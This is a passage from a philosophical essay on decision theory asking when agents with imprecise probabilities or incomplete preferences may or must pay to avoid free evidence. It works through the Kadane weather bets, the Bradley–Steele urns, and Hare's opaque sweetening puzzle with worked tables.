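Troffaes also proves that every option selected by Gamma-maximin is maximal, and that every E-admissible option is maximal. E-admissibility and maximality permit fewer options as an agent's credal set shrinks, while Gamma-maximin usually selects just one even if the agent knows nothing. This makes Gamma-maximin convenient for a sophisticated chooser, which needs to predict its own later choices. An agent that uses either of the other rules may know only that it will choose one of the options the rule permits.

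### Paying not to see a coin

Kadane and colleagues turned the example into a sequence of choices by adding a fair coin whose result has nothing to do with the weather. The coin makes possible a mixed bet, which is the bet on rain if the coin lands heads and the bet on dry if it lands tails. If rain has probability p, the mixed bet wins with probability

½ × p + ½ × (1 − p) = ½.

The p cancels, as the number of black marbles did in the urn case. So the mixed bet is worth exactly 0.5 under every function in the set, although each of its component bets could be worth anything from 0.25 to 0.75.

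Measured relative to the sure 0.4, declining to bet is worth 0, the mixed bet is worth 0.10, and a bet on rain and a bet on dry are each worth between −0.15 and 0.35. The agent can take the mixed bet without seeing the coin. Or it can see the coin first, receive a bonus of 0.05 for doing so, and then choose between betting on rain, betting on dry and declining. Seeing the coin does not rule out the mixed bet, which is the bet on rain after heads and the bet on dry after tails.

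An agent that uses Gamma-maximin must turn this offer down. After heads, the two bets each have a lowest value of −0.15, so the agent will decline both and get 0. It will do the same after tails. Looking is therefore worth only the bonus of 0.05, while the mixed bet is worth 0.10. Without the bonus, the agent would pay up to 0.10 to avoid seeing the coin.

The refusal comes from evaluating the mixed bet with a different probability function after each result. After heads, the bet looks worst under the function that gives rain a probability of 0.25, and after tails it looks worst under the one that gives rain 0.75. No single function in the set gives rain 0.25 after heads and 0.75 after tails, because the coin is independent of the weather under every function.

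Suppose we added a probability function on which rain has a probability of 0.25 if the coin lands heads and 0.75 if it lands tails. This function would give the mixed bet an expected value of −0.15, so a Gamma-maximin agent would decline the bet even without looking at the coin. Since it would expect to decline either way, it would look at the coin for the bonus. In the original case, the agent avoids the evidence only because it knows enough to rule this function out.

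Agents with imprecise beliefs who choose by the worst case don't always refuse free information. David Blackwell proved in 1951 that, for expected utility maximisers, a more informative experiment is at least as valuable as a less informative one, whatever the decision. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) identifies a restricted kind of imprecision for which Blackwell's ordering also holds under conditional Gamma-minimax, the version of worst-case choice that minimises worst-case expected loss after the data arrive. The result holds whether or not the agent can randomise.

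In the weather problem, randomising does matter. Suppose the agent can use a second fair coin to choose between rain and dry after seeing the first. If it commits to following the second coin before seeing how that coin lands, it again has a bet worth 0.10. Looking is then worth 0.15 with the bonus, so Gamma-maximin recommends it.

Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, shows that letting an agent randomize can halve the value of information. In one example, each of two treatments is worth 1 in a different one of two states and −1 in the other, and the states may have any probabilities. An agent who must name a treatment can guarantee only −1, while one who knows the state gets 1, so perfect information is worth 2 under Gamma-maximin. If the agent may toss a coin between the treatments, it can guarantee an expected 0, and the information is worth only 1.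 Iskandar excludes such mixtures unless they are explicitly added, because health services often can't assign a treatment policy at random. He also proves that information never has negative value if the agent applies Gamma-maximin to whole policies and may use policies that ignore the signal. The agent in the weather problem instead applies the rule afresh after seeing its signal, the coin.

### How pessimistic does the agent have to be?

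Gamma-maximin judges each option only by its worst case. Economists have asked whether milder pessimism has the same effect. They call a person ambiguity averse if she prefers known chances to unknown ones, and treat this as a matter of degree. In *Value of Partial Information*, Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) measure it by the value u that an agent assigns to a bet that pays 1 if won and 0 otherwise, when nothing is known about the chances of winning. A neutral agent sets u at ½, and an agent that assumes the worst sets it at 0.

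Their example uses two urns. Urn I holds six green balls, three blue ones and one of unknown colour. Urn II holds two green, five blue and three of unknown colour. Each urn is equally likely to be the true one, and you win 1 if you name it correctly. You may first see the colour of a ball drawn from the true urn. Without looking, your bet is worth 0.5. If you look, you will name Urn I after green and Urn II after blue. With u at ¼, and with updating that matches prior-by-prior conditioning, looking first is worth about 0.6. Even when u is 0, so that the agent assumes the worst about the unknown balls, looking is worth about 0.55, because the balls of known colour make the draw informative enough.

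Eichberger and Pasichnichenko then add ten balls whose colour and urn are both unknown, and find that some agents will refuse to look. With u at 0, the bet is worth ⅓ to an agent who doesn't look but only about 0.27 to one who does. Looking becomes worthwhile again once u rises above roughly 0.2. Pessimism alone is therefore not enough to make an agent refuse, because refusal also depends on how much imprecision the evidence brings.

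The model also separates two attitudes. An agent may dislike not knowing how likely each signal is, and it may dislike the imprecise beliefs it will hold after the signal arrives. In the weather problem, only the second dislike can apply, because the agent knows the coin is fair. Some people seem to avoid information in such situations. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko report a 2023 experiment by Kops and Pasichnichenko in which a majority of the ambiguity-averse subjects put a negative value on information.

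### Predicting which bet the agent will pick

Kadane and colleagues say that E-admissibility, unlike Gamma-maximin, does not devalue the information in the weather problem. The reasoning is easy to reconstruct. After either coin result, declining is not E-admissible, for the same reason that the sure 0.4 was not, so the agent will bet. An agent who could make the later choices using any one function in the set would prefer to look, because the best bet by that function is worth at least 0.10 and the bonus brings this to at least 0.15.

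No single probability function determines the agent's later choices. Whether the result is heads or tails, E-admissibility permits the agent to choose either the bet on rain or the bet on dry. It does not require the agent to coordinate the choice after heads with the choice after tails. This allows four patterns of choice, each with its own value, including the bonus.

| Pick after heads, pick after tails | Rain has probability 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
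|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, dry | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Dry, rain | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Rain, rain | −0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Dry, dry | 0.40 | 0.15 | −0.10 |
| Refuse to look, take the mixed bet | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If the agent will bet on different states after heads and after tails, looking has higher expected utility than refusing under every probability function, so E-admissibility requires it to look. The same is true if the agent will pick its bet at random with equal chances, because the bet then has a one-half chance of winning under every function.

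But suppose the agent foresees that it will bet on rain after either result. Under the function that gives rain a probability of 0.25, looking is worth −0.10 and refusing is worth 0.10. Refusing is better under that function, so E-admissibility permits it. It is also natural for an agent to bet the same way after heads as after tails, because the coin has no bearing on the weather.

The claim that E-admissibility does not devalue the information is therefore too strong for a sophisticated chooser, unless we add an assumption about how the chooser picks among permitted options. Iskandar similarly says that rules which permit several options need a further convention for selecting among them before they can put a single value on information. E-admissibility is still more favourable to looking than Gamma-maximin in this problem. When rain has a probability of ½, all four patterns are worth 0.15,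 so there is always a probability function under which looking is better, and the rule can't require refusal, though it may permit it.

Kadane and colleagues are less sure what to say about maximality. The three-act example shows why. Maximality permitted the sure 0.4 there, and it likewise permits the agent to decline both bets after seeing the coin, which E-admissibility rules out. An agent that declines whether the coin lands heads or tails ends up with only the 0.05 bonus, which is less than 0.10 under every function in the set.

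With a second coin, the agent could mix the bet on rain with the bet on dry after looking. The mixture would beat declining under every probability function, so maximality would also forbid declining, and the difference would disappear. Without the second coin, maximality permits more later choices that the agent would now want to avoid, and what it should do now depends on which of them it expects to make.

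### Taking away the opposite bet

In their second problem, Kadane and colleagues leave the agent with fewer options after it looks. Even E-admissibility then permits refusing to look, without any special pattern of bets on rain or dry. After heads the agent can only bet on rain or decline, and after tails it can only bet on dry or decline. In effect, the agent is offered only the mixed bet and must decide whether to see the coin before buying it. The prices and the bonus are the same as before.

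A gamma-maximin agent also refuses the evidence, for the same reason. After either result the bet has a lowest value of −0.15, so the agent will decline it, and it does better to take the mixed bet without looking. A second coin won't help this time, because mixing a bet whose lowest value is −0.15 with an option worth 0 can't guarantee more than 0.

The change is larger for an agent that uses E-admissibility. After heads, betting on rain is best if the probability of rain is above 0.4, and declining is best if it is below 0.4, so both are E-admissible. In the earlier problem, declining was also better than the bet on rain when the probability was below 0.4, but the bet on dry was then better still, with a value of at least 0.20. Declining is now E-admissible after heads because the bet on dry is no longer available, and after tails because the bet on rain is no longer available.

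| What the agent does after looking | Rain has probability 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets after heads and after tails | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Bets after heads only | −0.025 | 0.10 | 0.225 |
| Bets after tails only | 0.225 | 0.10 | −0.025 |
| Always declines | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Refuses to look, takes the mixed bet | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Under E-admissibility, a bet the agent need never take can affect whether it may decline a different one, because the rule doesn't compare options two at a time. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* notes that E-admissibility defines the set of permitted options directly, without first defining a preference relation. In pairwise comparisons, declining is unranked against betting on rain and against betting on dry. But when all three options are available, declining is not best under any of the agent's probability functions, so the agent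 may not decline.

Only two options remain after each result, so E-admissibility and maximality now permit the same choices. The agent is in a similar position to the committee of Mrs. Black and Mr. White, except that the committee was sure to turn down the bet after looking. This agent's rule allows it to take the bet but doesn't require it to. If it takes the bet whichever result it sees, it gets 0.15, more than it could get by refusing.

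Pedersen and Wheeler are right that E-admissibility can permit refusal but never requires it, so long as the agent treats its later choices as open. Their verdict is harder to maintain if the agent has found that it declines whenever it has no preference between betting and declining. It can then predict that looking will bring it only the bonus. Refusing is worth 0.05 more under every function in its credal set, so an agent that treats this prediction as fixed has to refuse under E-admissibility, as it would under Gamma-maximin.

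## Why maximality permits paying for ignorance, and when it requires it

An agent that knows it always declines in such cases can predict what it will do. Many agents can't, because the decision rule permits both betting and declining and they have no idea which they will choose. Bradley and Steele worked out how maximality should apply to such an agent and proved that it is sometimes permitted, but never required, to pay to avoid free evidence. But their proof doesn't account for anything the agent might know about how it picks among permitted options when no preference decides between them. If the agent has some quite ordinary knowledge of this kind, maximality does require it to pay.

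### A price for not learning the urn

Bradley and Steele's problem uses the committee's two urns, with their unknown split of colours, and the same bet on black, which gains 3 or loses 1. Before deciding whether to bet, the agent can learn which urn the coin selected, or it can pay a small price c not to learn. (Strictly, the evidence is then better than free, because the agent saves c by accepting it.)

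If the agent pays c not to learn the urn, its probability for black stays at ½. Betting is then worth 1 − c and declining is worth −c, so it bets. If it learns the urn, its beliefs dilate, and the bet is worth anything from −1 to 3, whichever urn it was. Declining is worth 0, so maximality permits both betting and declining.

Good's theorem applies to each committee member separately, so they may all seem to want to learn the urn, and a sensible decision rule should respect a unanimous opinion.

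Bradley and Steele reply that the theorem gives each member a reason to learn only if that member alone will make the later choice. The committee will make that choice, and for all Mrs. Black knows, it will do the opposite of what she would. The members are like two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, who both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, although neither can bring about mutual cooperation alone.

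### Valuing a choice that is still open

After learning, the committee could bet on both urns, on either one alone or on neither. Maximality permits all four combinations, and a member may not know which the committee will choose. Bradley and Steele therefore give learning a set of expected utilities under each probability function, one for each combination. For Mrs. Black, who is sure that all the black marbles are in X, the values are −0.5, 0, 1 and 1.5.

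| What the committee does after learning | Mrs. Black's calculation | Mrs. Black | Five black marbles in each urn | Mr. White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bets on X, declines on Y | ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Bets on both | ½ × 3 + ½ × (−1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Declines on both | ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Declines on X, bets on Y | ½ × 0 + ½ × (−1) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Ordinary maximality forbids an option A if some option B has higher expected utility under every function. In the extended version, each option may have several values under a single function, and B rules out A only if

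for every P in the set, the highest value of A under P < the lowest value of B under P.

So B must be better even if the agent's later choices turn out as badly as possible after B and as well as possible after A.

Paying has the single value 1 − c under every function. If c is 0.1, that value is 0.9, which lies between the lowest and highest values of learning under Mrs. Black's function. Her function alone is enough to prevent either option from ruling out the other, so the agent may learn or pay.

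Maximality permits the agent to pay as much as 1.5 to avoid learning the urn, because learning rules out paying c only when 1 − c is below −0.5. Paying 1.4 would leave the agent with an expectation of −0.4, although it could get 0 by learning the urn and declining the bet. But the agent doesn't know that it would decline. It might bet if the urn is Y and decline otherwise, and Mrs. Black values that plan at −0.5.

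Bradley and Steele chose the most permissive plausible version of the rule. They reasoned that if even this version required agents to pay for ignorance, every stricter rule would too. But a stricter rule can require payment even when the permissive one doesn't. Gamma-maximin, for example, is stricter than maximality and requires the agent to pay in this problem.

### The proof that learning is always permitted

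The urn result generalises to any decision in which the agent can choose from a fixed list of acts either now or after a free observation. Let P be any function in the credal set. For each possible result E, let A(E) be the act with the highest expected utility under P after conditionalising on E. No other act is better than A(E) under every function, because none is better under P, so maximality permits A(E) after E.

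This is true for every E, so the agent could end up choosing the act that is best under P given each result. One of the values of learning under P is therefore V(learn) from Good's proof, the value of looking first and then following P. By Good's theorem, this is at least V(now), the highest expected value under P of any act chosen without looking. So under P, the highest value of learning is at least as great as any value of not learning, and paying not to learn only widens the difference. Not learning can't rule out learning, so maximality always permits the agent to learn.

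The theorem carries over to E-admissibility. A(E) is best under P, so E-admissibility also permits it after E. Bradley and Steele extend this rule to open choices by permitting an option if, under at least one function, no alternative's lowest value exceeds the option's highest. By the proof, learning passes this test under every function, so the extended rule permits it. Paying to avoid learning can also pass, and for the urn problem Bradley and Steele point to the function with five black marbles in each urn, under which learning could be worth as little as 0.

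The proof fails for Gamma-maximin because that rule can forbid A(E). After the agent learns that the urn is X, betting is best under Mrs. Black's function, but Gamma-maximin forbids it because of Mr. White's function.

The combination of choices that makes learning attractive differs from one function to another. For Mrs. Black, it is betting on X alone, and for Mr. White, it is betting on Y alone. The agent can't do both, and the theorem doesn't identify a single way of choosing after the evidence that makes learning better than refusing under every function. Bradley and Steele still base their answer to a trilemma about imprecise beliefs on the fact that learning is always permitted.

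### Comparing sets of options

Molinari extends maximality in a different way, by comparing the sets of options that the agent might end up taking. His rule forbids a choice that leads to a set S if another choice leads to a set T that meets two conditions:

1. For every option in S, some option in T is better under every function.
2. For every option in T, some option in S is worse under every function.

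He applies it to White's painted coin, with a bet that gains $100 if the coin landed heads and loses $90 otherwise. Before you see the painted face, the bet is worth ½ × 100 − ½ × 90 = $5, so refusing to look leads to a set that contains only betting. If you look, your probability for heads will dilate and maximality will permit both betting and declining, so looking leads to a set that contains both.

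Suppose refusing to look costs $1. The rule permits looking, because you might then bet without having paid the fee, which is better than anything refusing can lead to. It also permits refusing, which is worth $4, because you might look and then decline the bet, which is worth $0. Molinari therefore reaches the same verdict as Bradley and Steele, that you may look and you may also pay a small price not to.

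Molinari's rule permits you to pay up to $5 not to look, but Bradley and Steele's permits any price below $50. The limits differ because Molinari's set leaves out the possibility of betting after one face and declining after the other. Suppose a probability function makes Q almost certain. If you bet only when "not Q" shows, you will bet half the time and nearly always lose $90, so looking is worth about −$45. Paying $49 not to look is worth slightly more, at −$44. If we add these mixed combinations to Molinari's set, his rule also gives a limit of $50.

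Even then, the rules can disagree in other cases. Suppose one door leads to a choice between 0 and 2 units of utility, another leads to a choice between 1 and 3, and you can't predict which you will take behind either door. Molinari's rule forbids the first door, because 1 is better than 0 and 3 is better than 2. Bradley and Steele's rule permits it, because you might take the 2 there and might have taken only the 1 behind the other door. Their rule compares the doors without any assumption about how your pick behind one relates to your pick behind the other.

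### When the agent must pay

Suppose now that the agent does know something about its picks. It expects to bet with probability q whichever urn it is told about, and its pick has no connection with the contents of the urns. Let k be the number of black marbles in X. If the urn is X, the bet is worth

3 × k/10 − 1 × (10 − k)/10 = 0.4k − 1.

If the urn is Y, which holds 10 − k black marbles, the bet is worth 3 − 0.4k. The coin selects each urn with probability ½, and declining adds nothing, so learning is worth

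½ × q × (0.4k − 1) + ½ × q × (3 − 0.4k) = ½ × q × 2 = q.

The k cancels, so learning is worth exactly q under every function in the credal set. Paying is worth 1 − c. If c is less than 1 − q, paying is better under every function, so maximality, E-admissibility and Gamma-maximin all require it. An agent that bets half the time must pay any price below 0.5 to avoid learning the urn. If the price is above 0.5, it must learn, and at exactly 0.5, it may do either.

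This doesn't contradict the theorem. Bradley and Steele's proof needs Mrs. Black's value of 1.5 to remain in the set of values for learning. If the agent picks by tossing a fair coin, each of the four combinations has a probability of ¼, and Mrs. Black can average their values to get (1.5 + 1 + 0 − 0.5) ÷ 4 = 0.5. Learning then has one value under her function instead of four, and it is below 1.

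The requirement can disappear if the agent is more likely to bet on one urn than on the other. Let r be the probability that it bets if the urn is X, and s the probability that it bets if the urn is Y. Mrs. Black values learning at 1.5r − 0.5s, and Mr. White values it at 1.5s − 0.5r. Every other function gives a value between theirs.

| Chance of betting on X, on Y | Mrs. Black | Five black marbles in each urn | Mr. White | Prices the agent must pay |
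|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Any below 0.5 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Any below 0.3 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | None |
| 1, 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | None |

In every row the agent bets half the time on average. In the last two, it favours X strongly enough for Mrs. Black to value learning at more than 1, so refusing the information can't be better under every function, even when refusing is free. An agent that bets equally often on both urns doesn't use what it learns, so it gets none of the benefit that Good's theorem guarantees for Mrs. Black. It also sometimes declines a bet that it would have taken without the information.

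The symmetrical case is plausible. The agent's probability for black ranges from 0 to 1, and the stakes are the same, whether it learns that the urn is X or Y. Only the label differs, so it would be odd for the agent to bet more often on one urn than on the other.

### What an agent can believe about its own picks

Whether the agent is permitted or required to pay therefore depends on whether it should have a value for q. Bradley and Steele's extended rule suits an agent with no information about which bets it will pick. Ordinary maximality gives the same verdicts if we enlarge the credal set to include every possible opinion about those picks, from certainty that the agent will bet only on X to certainty that it will bet only on Y.

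Some philosophers hold that an agent can't have probabilities for its own choices. *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* examines two arguments for this view from Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi. One starts from the idea that your probability for an event is the rate at which you would bet on it. If someone offers you a $100 prize for taking an umbrella, you will probably accept and take the umbrella. Your acceptance depends on the prize and on how much you mind carrying an umbrella, so it isn't evidence of how likely you thought you were to take one. The other is that such probabilities would be useless, since they can't help you choose among the options they describe.

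These arguments are weaker for later choices. A side bet on what the agent will do after learning the urn would still give it a reason to do that thing, so betting rates remain a poor way to measure q. But q is useful because it determines whether the agent should pay. The agent also isn't yet deliberating about the bet when it decides whether to learn, and Levi's thesis in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* concerns the options an agent is currently choosing among. Under that thesis, the agent must regard each of those options as a serious possibility, and may even give some of them a probability of zero. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, goes further and rejects the main arguments against having probabilities for one's present options.

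A sophisticated chooser already predicts its own later choices. In the urn problem, the agent is certain that it will bet if it pays not to learn. Bradley and Steele treat anticipated later choices as part of the state of the world, alongside facts such as which urn the coin selected. If the agent can be certain of some of these choices, it can presumably give others a probability of 0.5 when it has the evidence to do so.

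The agent can't set q at ½ just because it has no idea what it will pick. It also had no idea how the marbles were divided between the urns, and it treated that as a reason not to give a single probability for black after learning the urn. A precise q needs a basis, such as a long record of similar choices or a decision to pick by tossing a coin. The designers of an AI agent could also provide one, for instance by training it to choose at random between options it doesn't rank. When the agent knows q in one of these ways, it has no more reason to ignore it than to ignore the fairness of the coin that selects the urn.

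In an intermediate case, the agent knows that it will treat the urns alike but doesn't know how often it will bet. Learning may then be worth anything from 0 to 1, so the agent may pay any price up to 1 to avoid learning but never has to pay. Molinari's rule gives the same limit for the urns if the set for learning contains only betting and declining. Even so, the agent has little reason to learn when refusing is free, since learning can at best be worth as much as refusing.

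*Choosing How to Choose* (Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek 2025) evaluates picking strategies, which specify one option for each decision that an agent might face. You would need one if you were leaving instructions for a stockbroker without knowing which investments would be on offer. The paper shows that E-admissibility forbids any strategy that isn't almost certain to maximise expected utility under some single probability function. This rules out picking at random in many cases, even among options that E-admissibility itself permits. Maximality has the same consequence if the agent has precise probabilities over a broad enough range of decisions.

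In the urn problem, a coin determines which of two later decisions the agent faces. If X holds between three and seven black marbles, the best strategy is to bet on either urn. If it holds eight or more, the best strategy is to bet only on X, and if it holds two or fewer, only on Y. Neither always declining nor tossing a coin is best under any function in the agent's set. More generally, an agent whose picks all fit one function in its set never has to pay for ignorance, because, by Good's theorem, learning is at least as good as refusing under that function. But it may still be permitted to pay. For example, if the agent plans to bet only on X, Mr. White values learning at −0.5, so refusing remains admissible.

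Pettigrew and colleagues point out that such an agent looks rather like an ordinary expected utility maximiser, because it has to choose one probability function from its credal set and use it for every decision. They leave open how this differs from a permissive version of expected utility theory.

Maximality allows a less demanding policy that avoids the problem altogether. The agent remembers which act it would have taken without looking. After the observation it takes that act, unless another is now better under every function, in which case it switches to a better act that maximality permits. Looking is then at least as good as refusing under every function, because the agent does equally well when it keeps its original act and better under every function when it switches. Maximality therefore forbids this agent to pay anything to refuse.

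Unlike resolute choice in cases of temptation, the habit doesn't require the agent to act against its preferences, because the agent keeps to the original act only when it prefers no alternative. E-admissibility doesn't always permit the habit, since it may forbid the original act after the observation even though no single alternative is better under every function, just as it forbade the sure 0.4 in the rain example.

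This difficulty does not arise with the urns. Without looking, the agent would bet. After it learns which urn it has, declining is not better than betting under every function, so it still bets, whichever urn it is. Learning is then worth 1 under every function, the same as refusing the information for free. An agent with the same credal set and decision rule, but with a habit of declining when it has no preference, has q = 0 and must pay any price below 1 to avoid the same information.

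## When the gap lies in values: unwanted news and unwanted options

So far, every agent that paid to avoid free information had imprecise beliefs. An agent with precise probabilities may do the same if its preferences are incomplete. The simplest example is opaque sweetening, a puzzle from Hare's *Take the sugar*.

### Two boxes and a fair coin

A and B are two goods that the agent leaves unranked, such as a skiing holiday and a beach holiday. Someone tosses a fair coin to decide which good goes in which of two closed boxes, then adds a small bonus to one box. The agent knows which box has the bonus but not how the coin landed, and may take one box. A+ and B+ are the same goods with the bonus.

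Two utility functions represent the agent's preferences. A is worth 10 on both, B is worth 4 on one and 16 on the other, and the bonus adds 1 on both.

| | Function with B at 4 | Function with B at 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bonus box blind | ½ × 11 + ½ × 5 = 8 | ½ × 11 + ½ × 17 = 14 |
| Take the plain box blind | ½ × 4 + ½ × 10 = 7 | ½ × 16 + ½ × 10 = 13 |

The two boxes are equally likely to hold B, so B's value does not affect the comparison, even though it differs between the two functions. The bonus box is therefore better by exactly 1 on both functions, and the agent prefers it.

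Now suppose the agent can learn how the coin landed before it chooses. If the bonus box holds A, the choice is between A+, worth 11 on both functions, and B, worth 4 or 16. If it holds B, the choice is between B+, worth 5 or 17, and A, worth 10 on both. In each case there is a preference gap between the two options. If the agent will then pick at random, hearing the news is worth 7.5 on one function and 13.5 on the other. Paying 0.4 to stay ignorant and then taking the bonus box is worth 7.6 and 13.6, which is better on both functions, so the agent prefers to pay.

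An agent that picks at random still has equal chances of A and B after the news, but it now gets the bonus only half the time. If an agent takes the bonus box with probability q whichever good is inside, the news costs it 1 − q, as in the urn problem. If it has no idea how it will pick, Bradley and Steele's rule permits it either to pay to avoid the news or to hear it.

The news makes the two functions rank the boxes differently. Before the news, the bonus box is better by 1 on both functions. Afterwards, however the coin landed, it is better by 7 on one function and worse by 5 on the other. This is not dilation, because the agent gives each arrangement of the boxes a probability of ½ before the news and is certain of the arrangement afterwards.

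Good's theorem still holds for each function separately. An agent that valued B at 4 would use the news to take A from whichever box held it, and would expect 10.5 instead of 8. An agent that valued B at 16 would take B and expect 16.5 instead of 14. As with Mrs. Black and Mr. White, hearing the news has the higher expected value on each function only if that function alone will determine the later choice.

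### The case for taking the bonus

The agent refuses the news only because it prefers the bonus box while ignorant, and philosophers disagree about whether it should have that preference. Hare leans towards a view he calls prospectism, which permits an option if it has the highest expected utility under at least one coherent way of completing the agent's preferences. This is E-admissibility with a set of utility functions in place of a credal set. Prospectism requires the agent to take the bonus box.

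In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield set out two of Hare's arguments for this verdict and reject both. The first is that the bonus is a reason to take the bonus box, while anything the agent can say for the plain box, such as that it might hold A, is equally true of the bonus box. The second starts from a simpler case, in which a coin toss has put A or B into a single box and the agent may take it with or without an extra dollar. The agent should obviously take the dollar. The chances of each outcome are the same in the two-box case, so if only those chances matter, the agent should take the dollar there too.

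Bales and colleagues reply that the single-box case is obvious for a different reason: taking the dollar gives a better outcome however the coin landed, even if the coin is biased. With two boxes, the preference for the bonus depends on the coin being nearly fair. In the worked example, prospectism requires choosing the bonus box only if the chance that it holds A is between about 0.42 and 0.58. Outside that range, the boxes are unranked even before the news.

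They also object to counting reasons separately. Suppose your house has burnt down and a charity offers you one of two boxes. Each holds a voucher for a different clothes shop, one of which sells casual clothes, and a coin toss has decided which voucher is in which box. One box also has an extra dollar, and if the coin landed heads, both boxes have a suit as well. You would much rather have the suit with the casual shop's voucher than any other combination, and only the box without the dollar can contain that pair. You should clearly take that box. But if you list the chances of a suit and of each voucher separately, they are the same for both boxes, so the box with the extra dollar seems better.

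Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, defend the bonus box without counting reasons. Stochastic dominance requires you to prefer one gamble to another if, for every possible outcome, it gives you at least as high a chance of getting something you like at least as much as that outcome, and for some outcome a higher chance. For example, a gamble on a fair coin that pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails is better than one that pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails, even though it pays less on tails.

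They use an apple, an orange and some poison to show that the principle also applies to unranked goods. The agent may have a preference gap between the fruits, but either fruit is better than poison in every respect. So it shouldn't care whether a fair coin gives it the apple on heads and poison on tails, or the reverse. The same is true of the orange and poison. They then consider four gambles over three equally likely states.

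| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| Gamble 2 | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| Gamble 3 | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| Gamble 4 | Orange | Apple | Poison |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only in swapping poison with a fruit, so the agent should be indifferent between them. By transitivity, it should be indifferent between gambles 1 and 4. By the sure-thing principle, the agent can ignore state 3, because both gambles give poison there. They otherwise differ only in swapping the apple and the orange between two equally likely states, so the agent must be indifferent to that swap too.

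By the same argument, the agent should be indifferent between the two closed boxes before anyone adds the bonus. Adding the bonus to one box improves it however the coin landed, so the agent should then prefer that box. Avoiding this conclusion requires giving up transitivity, the sure-thing principle or the claim about swaps with poison.

### The case for judging state by state

The opposing view compares what the two boxes would give in each state. If the coin landed one way, the choice is between A+ and B, and if it landed the other way, between B+ and A. The agent has no preference in either case. Bales and colleagues propose that an option is permissible if, in every state, its outcome is no worse than any alternative's, which makes the plain box permissible.

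Francis and Gustafsson call one defence of this view the argument from full information. The agent already knows that it would have no preference between the boxes if it could see into them. It seems permissible to share the attitude of a better-informed self with the same values. In the worked example, that self is the agent as it would be after hearing the news.

Francis and Gustafsson reply that an agent can't always adopt the attitudes it would have with full information. Suppose a coin toss has put a bonus in one of two otherwise identical boxes. You know you would prefer one box if you could look inside, but for now you should be indifferent. Or suppose you can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet. You know that with full information you would prefer one of the bets to not betting, yet not betting may be the only sensible choice. So the argument needs a reason why a lack of preference,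 in particular, should also hold before the agent has full information.

Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, argues that expected value matters only as a guide to getting things of value. Suppose you want to give money to a meals programme or an arts programme, whose benefits you leave unranked. One office is to the east and the other to the west, but you have forgotten which is which. If you go east, you can also give a lift to a man carrying a heavy suitcase that way. Every way of completing your values gives going east the higher expected value, but you know that going east won't lead to a better outcome than going west, wherever the offices are. Schoenfield thinks a theory that requires you to go east has "an expected-value fetish". She compares it to a doctor who insists on spinach when everyone knows that kale is no less healthy.

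Francis and Gustafsson similarly accuse the other side of an "overall-ranking fetish". Suppose a job offers a choice between $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday and a gamble with an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. You may have a preference gap between the first package and each of the other two. But the gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so the first package is better on both counts if you value money and holidays linearly. You can reasonably prefer it to the gamble, even though you don't prefer it to either package the gamble might give you. You care about money and time off, not about whether one package ranks above another overall.

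Repeating the choice also makes it harder to justify turning down the bonus. Suppose the agent faces Hare's boxes twice, with a new toss each time. Half the time, the two bonus boxes hold one A and one B between them, and so do the two plain boxes. An agent that took both plain boxes then gets the same goods as it would have from the bonus boxes, but without the two bonuses. The state-by-state principle permits taking the plain box in each choice considered separately, but not taking both plain boxes as a single plan, because that plan has a worse outcome in some states. Over a hundred rounds, if utilities add up, the agent prefers the total from always taking the bonus box to the total from always taking the plain box about 91% of the time, and never prefers the plain total.

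### How the second view removes the aversion to news

The state-by-state view does remove the requirement to pay for ignorance. To apply it, treat the agent's later pick as part of the state.

| Good in the bonus box, box the agent would pick | Hears the news | Pays 0.4 to stay ignorant |
|---|---|---|
| A, bonus box | A+ | A+ less 0.4 |
| A, plain box | B | A+ less 0.4 |
| B, bonus box | B+ | B+ less 0.4 |
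| B, plain box | A | B+ less 0.4 |

Hearing the news gives a better outcome in two rows, and in the other two the outcomes are incomparable. Hearing it never gives a worse outcome, so the agent may hear the news.

Doody, in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, argues against prospectism using a case with the same structure. You can pay a small fee for the bonus box, or roll a die that gives you the plain box on one number and the bonus box on the other five. Prospectism requires you to pay any fee below a sixth of the bonus. But rolling the die is never worse than paying and is probably better, since you will probably get the same box without the fee. Doody concludes that rolling is permissible. An agent that hears the news and then picks at random is in the same position, except that its chance of the bonus is one-half instead of five-sixths.

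Stochastic dominance alone doesn't require the agent to pay either. It requires the agent to refuse the news when refusing is free, because refusing then gives even chances of A+ and B+, while hearing the news gives equal chances of A+, A, B+ and B. But once refusing has a price, only an agent that hears the news can get A+ or B+ without a deduction, so refusing no longer dominates. The requirement to pay comes from a stronger principle, that the agent must prefer any option with higher expected utility on every utility function in its set.

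Rejecting this stronger principle is costly. Schoenfield acknowledges that every theory then endorsed for such agents accepted it, including theories for agents with imprecise probabilities, so her argument calls for a new decision theory. It is tempting to make the state-by-state principle stricter and require any option that is never worse and sometimes better. That would forbid paying for ignorance altogether, but Francis and Gustafsson show that it leads to a cycle. Take three gambles over three equally likely states:

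| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble X | A+ | B | A |
| Gamble Y | A | A+ | B |
| Gamble Z | B | A | A+ |

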